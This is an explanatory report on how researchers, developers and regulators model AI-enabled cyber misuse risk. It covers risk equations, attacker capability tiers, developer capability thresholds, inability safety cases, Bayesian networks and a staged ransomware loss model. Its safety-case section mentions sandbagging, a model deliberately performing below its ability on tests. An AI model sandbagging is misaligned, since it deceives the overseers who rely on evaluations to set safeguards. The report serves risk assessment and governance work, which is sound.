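# Risk models for frontier AI misuse, from model capability to economic damage

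## What a misuse risk model contains

A misuse risk model is a structured account of how an AI system's capability could help someone cause harm, and of how likely and how large that harm would be. Researchers build these models for frontier AI, today's most capable general-purpose systems, to help developers and governments decide which systems are safe enough to release and with what safeguards. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act now calls on developers of the most advanced AI models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the code does not define those methods and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

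Cyberattacks have received the most attention so far. Attackers already use AI, and analysts can express much of the damage in dollars, which makes the arithmetic easier than for most other kinds of misuse.

### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Developers usually measure a dangerous capability with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which they score an AI model. In cybersecurity, the tasks may be hacking exercises, and the score is the share the model solves. The score is evidence about the hazard, the source of possible harm, but it does not measure how often harm will happen or how much it will cost.

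Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the distinction between hazard and risk with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it but a much greater risk to someone in a rowboat than to someone on a liner. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model, whose output should be in units of likelihood and harm.

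Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up money or passwords, shows that a model can have a harmful capability without a matching rise in attacks. Several studies have shown that language models can write fluent phishing emails, but *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) found no surge in attacks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in 2023 over 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that had given away free web domains. If losing free domains had such a large effect, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had limited attackers.

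Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the new tools, or that researchers may have tested the wrong skill. Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply, and a test of fluency would miss what those scammers want. The figures are now too old to be good evidence of how attackers use the systems of 2026. The reasoning holds up better, because the number of attacks could not have been inferred from the quality of the emails.

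Benchmark scores can understate the risk of damage as well as overstate it. A score depends on the tools and instructions that testers gave the model, and a determined attacker may build better ones, so a low score is weak evidence of safety.

### The links between capability and damage

A misuse risk model describes the steps that lead from an AI model's capability to economic damage. The first step after capability is access, because a capability that attackers can't use does no harm. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Others keep the weights on their own servers, where they can refuse requests and watch for abuse.

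In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research centre GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) defined a dangerous level of AI assistance and assumed by default that anyone could download the model without safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos then improved dramatically on the relevant skills. Halstead and Righetti still judged that AI had not reached the dangerous level, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong cyber safeguards. They found it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model of the same ability would reach it.

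The next part of a risk model is the attacker, who needs both a reason to use the system and the means to do so. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect financially motivated criminals to adopt AI where it cuts the cost of what they already do or lets them target many victims at once. They expect beginners to adopt it where it requires little expertise. The model then covers the number of attempts each attacker makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds against the target's defences, and the damage when it does.

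### The equation, with invented numbers

The last four links are quantities, and multiplying them gives the basic equation:

**annual harm = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success**

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four risk factors to estimate the expected annual economic damage from each type of cyberattack it models. Safety engineers often use three factors (frequency, probability and harm). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper also from SaferAI, splits frequency into separate estimates of actors and attempts because AI may both draw new people into crime and let each existing criminal work faster.

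Suppose that 100 actors each make 5 attempts a year, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. Suppose also that AI multiplies these four numbers by 1.2, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.1 respectively. All of these figures are invented and don't represent any real type of attack.

| Risk factor | Without AI | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 1.2 | 120 |
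| Attempts per actor per year | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 1.4 | 14% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | 1.1 | $1.1 million |
| **Expected annual harm** | **$50 million** | **2.772** | **$138.6 million** |

The $50 million is the baseline risk, the expected harm without the AI capability under assessment. Uplift is how much AI improves the attackers' results, represented here by the four multipliers. The marginal risk, $88.6 million a year, is the difference between the two totals.

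The harm nearly triples even though no single multiplier in the table exceeds 1.5. Applied one at a time, the four changes would add $10 million, $25 million, $20 million and $5 million, for a total of $60 million. The other $28.6 million comes from compounding, because the extra attackers also make more attempts and more of those attempts succeed. Errors compound in the same way, so an analyst who sets each of the four factors at twice its true value will estimate the harm at 16 times its true value.

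The example also shows that uplift alone does not determine the size of a risk. The same multipliers applied to a baseline of $50,000 would yield a marginal risk of $88,600, which is too small to concern a regulator. A risk model also needs a baseline estimate, which is often as hard to make as an estimate of AI's effect.

Analysts also have to say what the baseline leaves out. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI compare attackers who use AI with attackers who make little or no use of it. Halstead and Righetti compare a future advance with a world in which AI stops improving, so their baseline already includes any harm that existing systems cause. The marginal risks from the two studies are not comparable until someone reconciles these baselines.

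Murray and colleagues distinguish several forms of uplift. Volume uplift is an increase in the number of attacks, which in the invented example is 1.2 times 1.5, or 1.8. Efficacy uplift is an increase in the chance of success. Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, more valuable and better defended victims, which would mainly increase the damage per successful attack.

Researchers can measure some uplift directly by giving one group of people access to an AI model and comparing their results with those of a similar group without access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 trial that compared novices using several frontier models with novices using ordinary internet search on biosecurity knowledge tasks. Such trials provide evidence about what people can do, but they cannot show how many people would want to do harm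 or how often they would try.

Capability and access affect the equation's result through its four factors rather than as separate terms. Access is especially easy to overlook. For example, Murray and colleagues propose a sample question for experts about a criminal group "with full access" to a hypothetical AI model. An estimate that assumes full access does not account for the effect of the developer's safeguards unless the analyst adjusts for them separately.

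### Origins in nuclear power and aviation

Little of this method is new. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system by breaking the failure into smaller events. Interest in this approach grew after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that older methods had struggled to predict. Those methods tested a plant against a fixed list of severe accidents. The newer approach became known as probabilistic risk assessment.

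Kaplan and Garrick gave it a general form in 1981. A risk analysis, they wrote, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*) of a scenario, its probability and its damage. The risk is the complete set of triplets:

*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

The misuse equation fits this scheme, except that it multiplies probability by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk this way because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. Fifty attacks a year at $1 million each have an expected annual cost of $50 million, and so does a one-in-twenty chance each year of a single $1 billion attack, but an insurer or a government would prepare for the two differently. Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to report a curve showing the probability of reaching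 or exceeding each level of damage, and then a family of such curves to show how unsure the analysts were. Expected annual loss is a convenient summary of such a curve, but a poor one when most of the risk comes from a few very large events.

They also responded to critics who questioned the reactor study's total because no list of scenarios is ever complete. They proposed adding a category for all unlisted scenarios and arguing about its probability like any other. They also noted that the alternatives to building a reactor have unlisted scenarios of their own. Both replies are fair, though adding the category does not provide its probability.

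Such estimates can eventually support risk thresholds, which are limits stated as the likelihood and size of a harm. Murray and colleagues cite an example from aviation, a 1988 US Federal Aviation Administration rule under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can check a design against that limit.

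Classical risk methods fit AI imperfectly. Jackson and colleagues observe that these methods assume analysts can specify in advance how a system will fail, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Misuse adds a further difficulty because an attacker, unlike a faulty reactor part, may learn from failed attempts, as Touzet and colleagues note, and improve later ones. An analyst who treats every attempt as independent, with the same odds of success, will then underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

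Computer security has its own quantitative methods, which are closer to the problem of AI misuse. The best-developed, Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), divides cyber risk into the frequency of threatening events, the target's vulnerability and the size of the loss. Its users then run a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values for the uncertain inputs thousands of times to obtain a range of outcomes. Jackson and colleagues judge that FAIR and similar methods suit human attackers whose abilities change slowly, but lack the causal structure needed to trace what a particular AI capability makes possible.

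### Event trees and fault trees

The event tree is one of two kinds of diagram from nuclear engineering that recur in the AI literature. It starts from an initiating event and works forward. At a reactor, the event might be a loss of coolant. The tree then branches at each safety system according to whether it works or fails, and each path ends in an outcome such as safe shutdown or core damage. The analyst puts a probability on each branch and multiplies the probabilities along a path to find how likely that path is. For misuse, the initiating event could be the release of a capable AI model, with branches for whether attackers adopt it and whether defenders detect them.

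To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the unwanted result and works backwards to its possible causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and with OR where any one is enough. The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the result, which are natural places to add protection.

The probability of success in the equation usually combines the probabilities of several steps. Murray and colleagues break it down much like a fault tree, starting from the harmful event and working back to the steps it requires. Suppose the invented 10% comes from multiplying the chances of three necessary stages, 50%, 40% and 50%, where each figure assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. If AI raises the middle stage from 40% to 56% and leaves the others unchanged, the total rises to 14%, which gives the example's multiplier of 1.4. If AI made the middle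 stage certain to succeed, the total would rise only to 25%, because three in four attempts would still fail at one of the other two stages.

### Five levels of attacker

A teenager and an intelligence agency differ in every factor of the equation, and an average over all attackers hides those differences. Most cyber risk models therefore sort attackers by operational capacity, using a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The levels, OC1 to OC5, classify operations by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. The last column below gives Halstead and Righetti's rough estimate, from a small survey, of how many actors in the world can reach each level and no higher.

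| Level | People and time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Typical actors | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None in place beforehand | Hobbyists | About 1 million |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal cyber infrastructure | Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
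| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; also covers insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 100 to 1,000 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Leading state-sponsored groups | 10 to 50 |
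| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities | About 5 |

RAND describes the OC levels as thresholds along a continuum. Each level includes the abilities of those below it, and the same state can run a cheap operation one week and an OC5 operation the next. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5.

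RAND devised the scale to help AI companies decide how well to guard their models against theft, and this purpose shaped its categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that OC3 groups criminal gangs with disgruntled employees because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The two have little in common in ability or motive, which matters more for predicting the number of attacks than for estimating the cost of defence.

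Analysts care about the boundaries between levels because lowering the level a job requires can greatly increase the number of actors capable of it. If AI let one professional do a job that now takes ten, the pool would grow, by these estimates, from hundreds of groups to tens of thousands of individuals. How many of them would want to carry it out is a separate and harder estimate.

### Two meanings of "threat model"

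Much of this literature uses "threat model" where others write "risk model", which may mislead readers from computer security. In that field, a threat model usually describes the adversaries, attack paths and defences relevant to a given target, such as a bank's payment system. It helps the bank decide what to protect and need not include probabilities. Halstead and Righetti use the term more broadly, for an account of how an AI capability could lead to harm across society and how likely or large that harm might be. Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as the branch of risk modelling that covers adversaries who intend harm.

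People who assess AI misuse agree on most of the steps from capability to damage but disagree about how much they can usefully quantify. AI developers have mostly relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they commit to act, supported by qualitative threat models. SaferAI's researchers have tried to quantify every step in detail, giving each an estimate and a range of uncertainty. Halstead and Righetti use a model with only a few parameters and compare its result with direct forecasts, in which experts and experienced forecasters estimate the total harm without breaking it into parts.

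## Deciding by capability thresholds and qualitative threat models

Frontier AI developers usually set out their capability thresholds, and what they will do when a model reaches one, in a policy called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### Why developers act on capability

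A developer can test a model before releasing it, but cannot observe in advance how many criminals will use it or what they will steal. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compares four kinds of threshold by their relevance to risk and ease of measurement. Compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used in training, are the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more risk. Risk thresholds address risk directly but are hard to apply reliably, because estimates of future risk are so uncertain. Outcome thresholds are based on how much AI would help bring about a particular harmful event, which requires realistic and complete scenarios. Capability thresholds are a compromise between relevance and ease of measurement,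 and most of the Forum's members use them for cyber risk.

Data about attackers are also poor. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues on an expert workshop, notes that incident reports often omit the tools attackers used. Common databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record AI's role in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. As AI becomes routine in crime, researchers will also find it harder to observe attacks made without it, which they need to estimate a baseline.

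Numbers built on such data can mislead. A reader who sees an estimate of $88.6 million, for example, may not realise that its inputs were guesses. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a qualitative limit on cyber risk because, they wrote, tying test results to a numerical limit would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". Experts at the 2026 workshop had a similar worry about very detailed models, because a few poorly grounded assumptions can greatly change the results.

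The best argument for capability thresholds, though, is that a developer sometimes doesn't need the missing numbers. If a model gives attackers no help, every multiplier in the basic equation is 1 and the marginal risk is zero, however many attackers there are and whatever each attack costs. A convincing test result can then rule out marginal risk without any estimate of criminal behaviour. The argument fails once a model gives some help, because the marginal risk then depends on the number of attackers and the size of their targets.

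### From threat scenario to safeguard

The Forum's report describes how a developer decides what to test. Staff begin with a severe outcome, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and write scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. They then look for bottlenecks, the stages that stop most attackers today. AI help at a bottleneck could change who is able to succeed, so the developer tests whether the model can give that help and blocks requests for it.

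Members have largely settled on two thresholds for cyber risk. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can carry out whole attacks without human involvement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of this approach. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI tracks a type of capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm and be measurable. The harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement criterion excludes dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for, though OpenAI puts some of these in a separate research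 category.

OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity is based on a scenario in which AI removes a bottleneck and multiplies the volume of existing attacks, upsetting the balance between attackers and defenders. A model reaches the threshold if it can automate complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then protect the model against theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Before using the model widely inside the company, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself misbehaving.

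The "Critical" threshold covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level instruction. OpenAI has not yet specified safeguards for that level and commits to halting further development of such a model until those safeguards are specified.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document covering the company's legal duties, describes automated tests with score levels fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show that the model was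 below it, which is a sensible way to handle weak tests.

The Forum acknowledges that its members have not agreed on what makes uplift "significant" or on which combination of test results shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Their frameworks concentrate on attackers with little skill and generally have no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which could do the most damage. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception because its top level includes a model that lets a well-resourced expert develop and use new strategies against hardened targets.

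Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds of this kind. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if they were above them and the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic changed this structure with version 3 in 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, is organised around a roadmap of safety goals and a series of published risk reports, with rules for external review. In April, Anthropic had already given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, the power to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

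GovAI judged that honesty about constraints was, on balance, better than retaining commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice. It added that whether the change is an improvement depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. A risk report can discuss matters that a fixed threshold leaves out, but outsiders lose a rule they could have held the company to.

### The inability safety case

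A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and aircraft have long used them. An inability safety case rests on the claim that an AI model cannot enable a stated harm even with no safeguards at all. Goemans and colleagues, working at GovAI and the UK's AI Safety Institute, wrote a template for such a case in cybersecurity, because developers were already relying on the argument without spelling it out. It has six main steps:

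1. **State the objective.** The developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. The template assumes that someone else has decided what is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account.
2. **Divide the possible attacks.** The developer can list conventional attacks and test for them. It cannot list attacks of a kind nobody has seen, so it must watch for them after release, revise the case when they appear and be ready to take the model offline.
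3. **Choose the risk scenarios.** Each combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The developer starts with the easiest, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. In the template's example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
4. **Choose proxy tasks.** These are hacking exercises that the developer can score and that should predict success in the real scenario. To set the pass mark, researchers find out how people at different skill levels perform without the model.
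5. **Run the tests.** The model may work alone or with some human guidance, or volunteers may use it as an assistant. The case succeeds if the non-expert with AI does no better than a non-expert could, and in particular does not reach the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up.
6. **Show that the tests brought out the model's full ability.** Testers should give it good tools and instructions, and train it further on similar tasks if the scenario involves a capable attacker. They should also consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

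Goemans and colleagues list "defeaters", which are specific ways the argument could fail. A company under commercial pressure might choose tasks that its model does badly. A state might have private data on software flaws that would let it train the model further than the testers could. Damage from a new kind of attack might spread faster than the developer can respond, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Listing these weaknesses is one of the main benefits of the exercise, because a reviewer can then ask what the developer has done about each.

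The template can also miss increases in total harm, because it defines uplift as raising an attacker to a higher level of skill. A model that let existing criminals attack twice as often, without making any of them more skilled, would pass. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for work on how AI might increase the number and scale of attacks. They also assume that many risks, each acceptable alone, remain acceptable together, which nobody can check without a way to add them up.

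Another difficulty is that the template treats each claim as either true or false. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions could attach probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument. This would bring back some of the quantification the method avoids, though the numbers would measure confidence in the evidence rather than the behaviour of criminals.

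Inability arguments also work only until models cross the thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on these arguments, but that developers would eventually need others as systems improved. This has begun to happen for cyber risk. Halstead and Righetti's judgement about Claude Mythos, for example, rested on Anthropic's access restrictions rather than on any clear limit to the model's ability. A developer in that position has to show that its safeguards are good enough, which requires some idea of how much risk remains with them in place.

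### How much risk remains

Capability thresholds define when a developer should act, and the framework may list what to do, but neither measures how likely harm is after the developer has acted. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues object that a developer therefore cannot tell whether its safeguards are in proportion to the danger.

Vague wording makes the problem worse. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that companies' cyber thresholds relied on undefined terms such as "meaningful" and "material". A few thresholds have been numerical. The AI company Magic set one at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs for certain operations. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity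 on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the measure, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues could not establish why.

Many companies use AI that is already available as the baseline for judging a new model, which can also hide a growing risk. If each of ten successive models made attackers 10% more effective than the last, no single release might look significant, yet attackers would end up about 2.6 times as effective as when they started. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how much difference withholding the newest model would make.

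Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' written policies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, largely because they published concrete scenarios or steps leading to harm. The other ten scored between 4% and 29%. The median score was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which covers setting a risk tolerance and linking it to measurable thresholds.

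No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, or showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit. None committed to a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users could trick the model into complying with forbidden requests.

These ratings should be read with some care. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, not what they did, and they worked at SaferAI, which favours quantitative modelling and based the criteria on its own earlier proposal. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. A company could do well on one part of the exercise and badly on another, as xAI did with only 5% for the treatment of risk. The ratings also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The missing elements are better evidence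 than the percentages, because anyone can check whether a published framework contains a probability.

Avoiding unreliable numbers is therefore only a partly convincing reason to use capability thresholds. A company that releases a model with a given set of safeguards has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it has estimated that level. Not giving a number avoids false precision, but makes it harder for outsiders to notice if the company later accepts more risk.

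### Harm levels in law and company policy

Several laws and company policies put numbers on the size of a harm. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to the workshop paper. OpenAI uses much the same threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with that law, and a far higher one in its *Preparedness Framework*.

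| Law or policy | People harmed | Economic damage | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 deaths | Over $1 billion | Events to which a model could plausibly contribute |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident to which a model materially contributes |
| xAI's framework (2025) | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Weapons of mass destruction, or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
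| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Severe harm in any category it tracks |

One of OpenAI's two financial levels is at least 200 times the other. The company says it may define catastrophic risk differently in the *Preparedness Framework* because that document reflects its own evolving practice, while the other document covers legal requirements. The gap matters for risk models because a cyberattack that cost $5 billion would be catastrophic under the legal definition but fall far below the company's own definition of severe harm.

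None of these levels is a complete risk threshold, because none sets a maximum probability. OpenAI's legal framework refers to "foreseeable and material" risks, but a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-ten-thousand chance could both fit that description.

Counting single incidents also works poorly for some cyber risks. If AI helped criminals steal $1 million from each of 5,000 small firms, the total would be $5 billion, but no single theft would come near $1 billion. The scenario behind OpenAI's High threshold, a large increase in the volume of existing attacks, could cause damage this way. OpenAI's legal definition isn't limited to single large incidents, but it gives no figure for accumulated losses.

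SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and, as Stelling and colleagues report, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is still unclear what counts as a violation. The law makes a framework more than a voluntary promise, but it may also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The European Union is more concerned with method. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice, and must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code calls on developers to model systemic risks (Measure 3.3) and, separately, to estimate them. Systemic risks are the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, drafted an example framework based mainly on the code, in which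 a developer identifies its risks, analyses them and then decides whether to accept them. A list of capability thresholds would cover only part of that process.

In September 2026, "state of the art" still had no agreed meaning, so it was hard to say how much more a developer must do. OpenAI's response shows how much discretion this leaves. The company writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence. But its published risk tiers describe a model's abilities in words, and the upper two closely follow the High and Critical thresholds of the *Preparedness Framework*. The tiers give no probabilities, so outside readers cannot use them to check the company's estimates.

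### Working backward from intolerable harm

Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose starting from the harm that society refuses to tolerate and working out what it implies for an AI model's capabilities. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has several possible states with a probability for each, and an arrow shows that one node's probabilities depend on another's. New evidence about any node updates the probabilities of the rest.

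A network with two nodes and invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose modellers think there is a 20% chance that an AI model has some dangerous capability. They put the chance of intolerable harm within a year at 10% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of harm is:

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

To reason backward, the modellers assume the harm has happened and ask what probably led to it. The chance that the model had the capability rises from 20% to about 71%, because that case accounts for 2.0 of the 2.8 percentage points in the total probability of harm. In a larger network, they would use the same calculation to find the combinations of causes that most often lead to disaster.

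To get a threshold from that calculation, someone must also set a maximum acceptable chance of harm. If the limit were 5%, with the other estimates unchanged, the chance of harm would reach it when the chance that the model has the capability was about 44%. A developer whose tests left it more than 44% confident that the model had the capability would have to add safeguards or delay release. If better defences lowered the 10% figure, this threshold would rise, whereas a fixed capability threshold would stay the same.

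The white paper applies the idea to phishing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues break the risk into nodes, such as the realism of the messages, how well attackers choose their targets and the volume of attacks, and suggest evidence for each. Some of this evidence would be hard to use. For example, the Anti-Phishing Working Group observed roughly four times as many phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025 as in the same quarter of 2020, but that period began more than two years before ChatGPT was released, so a modeller would still have to judge how much of the increase was due to AI.

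The example starts from a sample statement about AI causing a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". Jackson, Raman and colleagues acknowledge that this statement has some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' policies. They present the decomposition as their contribution and do not calculate a threshold at which a developer should act.

A full network would be hard to build. In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that the number of probabilities can grow exponentially with the connections between nodes. A node that depends on five others, each with four possible states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 1,024 combinations, and most would have to come from expert judgement. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it struggles to represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. It is also unclear whether anyone could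 check the results against real events, a problem Bayesian networks share with other numerical models of AI misuse.

Setting a threshold also calls for more caution than comparing safeguards. A risk model that covers only some of the ways harm could occur will tend to underestimate the total. It may still show which of two safeguards prevents more damage, but a developer that used its estimate to declare a system safe could be badly wrong. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest using conservative assumptions and upper estimates when setting thresholds.

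The network cannot determine the limit itself, which is 5% in the invented example. Jackson, Raman and colleagues regard this limit as a choice for society, and note that most people exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks did not choose the risk and have little influence over the companies that create it.

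## Quantifying every link in the chain

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published Bayesian networks for nine types of cyberattack. Each network uses what an AI model can do to estimate how much money victims would lose in a year. Murray and colleagues relied heavily on expert judgement for the inputs because most of the quantities lack good data. They argue that the numbers are still useful because they make disagreements easier to examine. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may mean very different things, but if they give different figures for the same stage of an attack, they can work out why. The accompanying methods paper adds that events can show a numerical model to be wrong. If it predicts a tenfold rise in losses and losses barely change, someone needs to review its inputs.

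### The six steps

1. **Choose the risk scenarios.** Each combines an actor, a target and a type of attack. Murray and colleagues picked nine from hundreds of possible combinations.
2. **Build a model of each scenario.** It contains the four risk factors of the basic equation (actors, attempts, probability of success and damage) and divides the probability of success into stages.
3. **Estimate the baseline risk.** The modellers give every factor a value for attackers who make little or no use of AI, mostly from past attacks and industry surveys. A cybersecurity expert then reviews the values.
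4. **Choose key risk indicators.** These are measurable signs of what an AI model can do. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and assigned one of them to each factor they expected AI to change.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts judge what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
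6. **Combine the estimates.** A Monte Carlo simulation turns the ranges for the separate factors into a range for annual loss.

The fifth step is the hardest. There is no known relationship between a model's ability to solve hacking puzzles and the number of active criminal gangs, so experts have to estimate it. People can then use the resulting mapping to look up a new AI model's estimated risk from its benchmark scores without convening the experts again, at least until AI models can solve every task on the benchmarks.

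### Ransomware against a small firm

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so criminals can demand money to restore them. Murray and colleagues published their model of ransomware against small firms in the most detail, and it is the only one of the nine for which human experts estimated the uplift. The attacker is an OC3 group of about ten people with roughly $1 million. Besides encrypting files, the group steals data and threatens to publish it. Its victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million.

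In the model's baseline, about 10 such groups worldwide each make about 200 attempts a year. An attempt begins when a group tries to enter the network of a firm it has already found to be vulnerable. Searching the internet for vulnerable firms doesn't count. If it did, the number of attempts would be far higher and the chance of success far lower, so a better estimate of either figure has to use the same definition.

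Murray and colleagues divide an attempt into stages using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour from the American non-profit MITRE. It lists 14 "tactics", which are goals an attacker may need to achieve, and many "techniques" for each. The small-firm model needs estimates for nine tactics.

| Stage (ATT&CK tactic) | What the attacker must achieve | Chance of success, given success so far | Chance of getting this far |
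|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | Enter the network | 60% | 60% |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain greater control | 70% | 21% |
| Discovery | Learn what the network contains | 85% | 17.9% |
| Lateral Movement | Reach other machines | 65% | 11.6% |
| Collection | Gather valuable data | 90% | 10.4% |
| Command and Control | Keep contact with the machines | 90% | 9.4% |
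| Exfiltration | Copy the data out | 85% | 8.0% |
| Impact | Disrupt the firm's systems | 80% | 6.4% |

A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million on average, most of it for recovery rather than ransom. Simple multiplication then gives the baseline:

**10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

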